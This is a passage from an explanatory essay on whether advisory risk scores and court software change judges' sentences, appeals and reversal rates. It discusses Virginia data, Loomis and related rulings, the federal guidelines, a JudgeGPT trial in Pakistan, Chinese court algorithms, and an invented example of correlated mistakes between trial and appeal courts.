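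The harsher sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend as accurate weighting or as serving a legitimate aim. Unrecorded facts about the cases could explain some of the difference, and so could bias, but we can't tell from these data how much is due to each.

Other patterns fit accurate weighting well. If a tick lowers a judge's estimate of risk, a missing tick has to raise it, so an accurate judge would become stricter with offenders who don't get one, as Virginia's judges did. The jump in sentences at the cut-off also makes sense if the judge looks only at the front page, but not if she reads the score inside, because one point hardly changes the risk. But a judge who wants to save effort or avoid criticism would produce the same jump, since a tick spares her from writing reasons and gives her something to cite. Virginia's legislature decides every eight years whether to reappoint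 her, and since 2009 it has formally considered how closely she follows the guidelines.

The decline in the tool's influence is just as ambiguous. Judges may have learned that the score added little to what they already knew, which would be a good reason to give it less weight. They may also have forgotten their training, or lost interest once the tool was no longer new. In a statewide survey of Virginia judges that the 2019 draft cites, only half said they always or almost always considered the tool's results, and 38% said they relied mainly on their own experience. Garrett and Monahan likewise found that judges varied widely in how they used the tool.

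Some overrides had nothing to do with the judge's opinion of the score. Research by Garrett and colleagues, also cited in the draft, suggests that judges divert more low-risk offenders in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment. In a county with no such programme, a judge may accept that an offender is low-risk and want to keep him out of jail, but have nowhere to send him.

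## Whether advisory scores change appeals and reversals

No published study seems to have compared reversal rates before and after judges began to see risk scores. The studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review measure detention, sentences and reoffending instead. The available evidence is indirect. Appeal courts have explained how judges may use scores, and researchers have counted appeals after courts adopted other kinds of tools.

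### Why reversals are hard to study

Reversals of sentences are rare, partly because many American defendants give up the right to appeal when they plead guilty. If 2% of offenders appealed their sentences and 5% of those appeals succeeded, courts would reverse one sentence in 1,000. A study as large as Stevenson and Doleac's in Virginia, with about 65,000 cases, would then contain about 32 reversals from before judges had the tool and 32 from after. Chance alone could produce a gap of 16, so the study probably couldn't detect a change in the reversal rate of less than about 50%.

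Appeal courts don't overturn a sentence just because they would have chosen a different one. In Wisconsin, a judge errs if she gives no reasoned explanation, relies on facts that aren't in the record or misapplies the law, for example by using an improper factor. A defendant who claims that the judge used an improper factor must prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Scores could therefore make sentences much better or worse without changing how many of them a higher court overturns.

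Scores may also change which cases people appeal. Suppose defendants appeal 100 rulings and win 10 times, a reversal rate of 10%. If the 50 defendants with the weakest cases then decide not to appeal because of the scores, and the same 10 win, the rate doubles to 20% even though the judges have made no more mistakes.

### What *Loomis* allows

The leading ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not meant to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge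 ruled out probation, citing the scores along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Loomis argued that the judge's use of his COMPAS score violated his right to due process. He couldn't check the score's accuracy because COMPAS's maker keeps its method secret. He also objected that the score described a group instead of him and took account of his gender. An expert witness testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or from another state.

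The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind the score, which came from public records and his own answers, and that a judge who is free to disagree with a score can still treat the offender as an individual. It also found that the score had not been decisive, because the judge had given independent reasons. When Loomis first challenged the sentence, the judge had also said he would have imposed it without COMPAS, but any judge can say this and a higher court can hardly check it.

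Under the ruling, judges in later cases may not use a score to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they must explain what else supports the sentence. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, they may use it as one factor in deciding whether to divert an offender from prison, whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, and the terms of supervision. These uses are hard to separate from the forbidden ones, because if a judge concludes from a score that supervision would be unsafe, the offender will probably go to prison.

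Reports that include a COMPAS score must also carry five warnings:

- The maker's secrecy prevents anyone from disclosing how the tool calculates scores.
- Scores rest on group data and can't identify particular high-risk individuals.
- Nobody has validated the tool on Wisconsin's population.
- Studies have asked whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its developers built it for decisions that prison and probation staff make after sentencing.

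The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, *State v. Loomis*, argues that the warnings are unlikely to work because they don't tell judges how far to discount a score. This is a serious weakness, since a judge can't combine a score with her own information unless she knows what probability it stands for. The comment also argues that judges are likely to anchor on the score, moving their estimates towards it even if they distrust it. The modest effects of scores in Virginia and Dane County suggest that anchoring is often weak.

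Justice Abrahamson, one of the judges who decided *Loomis*, wrote that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get". She criticised her colleagues for refusing to let the maker of COMPAS submit a brief. She would also have required trial judges to record the tool's strengths and weaknesses and its relevance to the offender. This requirement would give a higher court more to review, but it would also give judges who want to save effort a reason not to mention the score.

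### Whether following or departing is safer

Six years earlier, in *Malenchik v. State*, the Indiana Supreme Court considered a defendant's complaint that the judge had counted his scores against him. The court ruled that scores may inform a sentence but not replace the judge's decision, and it found no error because these scores had only supplemented other evidence. The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices say sentencing scores can be used* explains that judges can use scores to tailor a penalty to the offender, but not as aggravating or mitigating factors that set its length.

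On the same day, the Indiana Supreme Court ruled on the opposite complaint in *J.S. v. State* (2010). A man convicted of child molesting argued that the trial judge should have treated his relatively low score as a mitigating circumstance. The *Malenchik* rule didn't allow this, so a judge in Indiana can disregard a low score without giving the defendant a ground for appeal.

In *State v. Gordon* (2018), Iowa's supreme court refused to consider a due process objection to risk tools because the defendant hadn't raised it at sentencing. A defendant whose lawyer says nothing about the score at the hearing may lose the chance to challenge it, which is another reason reversals over scores are rare.

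In these states, a judge best protects herself from reversal by giving reasons that would support the sentence without the score. This works equally well whether she follows the score or departs from it. If anything, following it is slightly riskier, because only a judge who uses a score can rely on it too much. In the earlier example of reversal aversion, a judge released a man she thought dangerous because the higher court could see only his 30% score. The Wisconsin and Indiana rulings give her little reason to defer to the score like this at sentencing, since neither court tests a sentence by comparing it with the score. Judges who follow scores to protect themselves are probably more worried about newspapers and voters than about appeals.

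### The federal sentencing guidelines

Federal judges also receive a calculated recommendation that they may reject. The sentencing guidelines use the seriousness of the offence and the offender's criminal record to set a range of months in prison. Judges generally had to stay within that range until *United States v. Booker* (2005), in which the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory and told appeal courts to check whether sentences were reasonable.

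Two later rulings settled how far following the range protects a sentence on appeal. *Rita v. United States* (2007) lets an appeal court presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. *Gall v. United States* (2007) forbids it to presume that a sentence outside the range is unreasonable. Brian Gall faced a range of 30 to 37 months for his part in selling ecstasy, but the judge gave him probation because he had left the conspiracy and rebuilt his life. An appeal court overturned the sentence, and the Supreme Court restored it. Appeal courts must defer to the sentencing judge whether the sentence is inside or outside the range, though a large departure needs a stronger justification than a small one.

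Judges are therefore slightly less likely to be reversed when they follow the guidelines than when they depart from them. The rulings on risk scores give no such advantage to judges who follow the scores. A legislature that wanted judges to follow scores more often could create that advantage by adopting a presumption like *Rita*'s, but this would also discourage judges from acting on useful private information that is hard to explain.

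In *Rita*, the Supreme Court allowed such a presumption because it thought a sentence more likely to be reasonable if the judge and the commission that wrote the guidelines had both arrived at it. But their agreement adds no evidence if one only repeats the other. When a sentence falls within the guideline range or matches a risk score, an appeal court can't easily tell whether the judge reached it independently.

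The guidelines are an imperfect comparison for scores because they set a policy about punishment, whereas a score predicts behaviour. A judge may therefore depart from a guideline range without doubting any prediction. *Booker* and *Gall* also changed judges' sentencing powers and how closely appeal courts reviewed their sentences at the same time, so a change in reversal rates after either ruling could come from both changes.

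### A trial of a legal assistant in Pakistan

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI in courts. It tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot that helps Pakistani trial judges with legal research and drafting but doesn't give them a risk score or a prediction of guilt. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which is now several generations old, and searches about 128,000 court opinions and 943 statutes.

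The researchers randomly divided 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges, into three groups. One got the chatbot and training in how to use it, another got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use the chatbot sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who got the chatbot and the general course.

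Mehmood and colleagues measured appeals only for whole districts. They compared districts where many judges had received the chatbot and its training in March 2024 with districts where few had. Where the share of such judges was 20 percentage points higher, courts resolved about 6% more cases by the end of the year, and appeals fell by about 0.15 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate. If the relationship is linear, giving the tool and training to every judge would reduce the appeal rate by less than 5%.

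This is mildly reassuring, because judges who rushed their cases might have provoked more appeals. But the figures cover only the first nine months and only appeals heard by another judge of the same court. The researchers could not yet count reversals or appeals to Pakistan's High Courts, which may take several years to decide an appeal.

They therefore had a language model compare opinions that the same judge had written before and after the training. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and its training, and 42% for judges without the chatbot. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with the model's choice about 71% of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other. A clearer opinion may be easier to defend on appeal, but it can still reach the wrong result.

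### Deviation alerts in China

Chinese courts use software that puts more direct pressure on judges. Luo's *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* describes systems that warn a judge when her draft ruling departs from earlier rulings or official guidelines. She must justify the departure to the court's leaders before issuing the ruling. Judges must also search for similar cases, which an algorithm selects, and internal court authorities often decide what counts as similar. In March 2026, China's top judge said that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges bear judicial responsibility (Caixin Global, 2026), but a judge with sole responsibility for a ruling can still face pressure to follow the software.

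An alert compares a ruling with what other judges did, whereas a risk score predicts what the defendant will do. An alert also moves part of the review to before the ruling. This could reduce reversals either by catching mistakes early or by leading trial and appeal judges to make the same ones. Luo argues, based on fieldwork and documents rather than counts of appeals, that appeals are becoming less meaningful because rulings already carry the algorithm's authority.

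National figures can't show whether advisory scores change appeals or reversals. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites court statistics that put the reversal rate on appeal at 10–11% from 2021 to 2023. Many courts had adopted such software before then, so these figures include no earlier rate for comparison. *AR-Bench* (2026) reports that the number of appeals rose by 65.8% between 2015 and 2024. The additional appeals may have been stronger or weaker than earlier ones, which could also have affected the reversal rate.

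These rates also mean something different from American ones, because Chinese appeal courts can re-examine the facts and accept new evidence. In one case that Yang and colleagues collected, a trial court ordered a driver to pay for repairs to a car he had hit. The appeal court cancelled the order after obtaining police camera footage in which the other driver admitted that the car already had some damage. The trial court may have ruled sensibly on the evidence it had.

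### Algorithms that assign cases

Zuo (2025), in *Algorithm as Manager*, measured both appeals and reversals, but the algorithms assign cases to judges and don't advise them on rulings. Between 2014 and 2020, Chinese provinces stopped letting court staff assign cases by hand. Eight provinces in the study switched to random assignment and 18 to machine learning. In this preliminary draft, Zuo used 66 million case documents to compare courts that had switched with courts that would switch to the same system later.

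| Change per court division per quarter | Random assignment | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 6.1 more | 0.9 fewer |
| Reversals | 0.2 more | 0.2 fewer |

Only the rise in appeals under random assignment is clearly different from zero. Before the change, experienced judges tended to get the more complex cases. Random assignment ended this pattern and machine learning weakened it, which may explain why only random assignment led to more appeals. Judges also wrote shorter rulings and cited fewer laws after their courts switched to random assignment.

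The extra appeals may have been unusually weak. Before random assignment, people appealed about 21% of cases in these courts, and higher courts reversed about 2% of all cases, so roughly one appeal in ten succeeded. At that rate, six more appeals should have produced about 0.6 more reversals, slightly above the range Zuo's estimate allows. Alternatively, some appeals may have been undecided when the data ended. Zuo also suggests that people may have appealed more because they thought the new judges were less experienced or the higher courts less corrupt, so the appeal rate may partly reflect what the losing side believes about the courts.

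The reversal rate in these courts was 2% of all cases but about 10% of appeals. A study of risk scores should report both rates, since scores could change how many people appeal as well as how many of them win.

### When both courts use the same score

A reversal is evidence of a mistake only if the higher court can detect mistakes in a way the trial judge could not. If both courts use the same score, the higher court can lose that advantage. In an invented example, people appeal all 1,000 of a court's rulings, and each ruling has two possible outcomes, one of them right. A judge working alone gets 200 wrong. An appeal court that reviews the cases independently reverses half of her wrong rulings and none of her correct ones. A score would get 150 wrong, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. Any court that uses the score always follows it.

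| Who uses the score | Trial judge's mistakes | Reversals | Mistakes left after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither court | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Trial judge only | 150 | 75 | 75 |
| Appeal court only | 200 | 290 | 150 |
| Both courts | 150 | 0 | 150 |

When both courts adopt the score, the trial judge makes fewer mistakes and the reversal rate falls from 10% to zero. But the number of wrong final rulings rises from 100 to 150, because the appeal court now makes the same mistakes as the trial judge and corrects none of them. When only the appeal court uses the score, it reverses 29% of rulings, including 120 correct ones, and also leaves 150 wrong final rulings. The result is best when the trial judge uses the score and the appeal court's review stays independent, and the reversal rate is then between zero and 29%.

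Real appeal courts defer more and follow scores less than in this example, so the effect would be smaller. It could still mislead a court that treated a falling reversal rate as proof that its tool worked. Predictions of guilt would be especially hard to check using reversal rates. If the trial and appeal courts both acquitted everyone in a group with a 5% base rate, people in the group would lose their legal reason to comply, but there would be no reversals to show it.

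A court could learn more by giving a random sample of its cases to other judges, who would decide them again from the full record without seeing the score. Random sampling would keep the results from depending on who chooses to appeal, and hiding the score would keep it from influencing the second decision. The second judges would still lack whatever the first judge noticed at the hearing, so some disagreements would reflect her private information rather than her mistakes.
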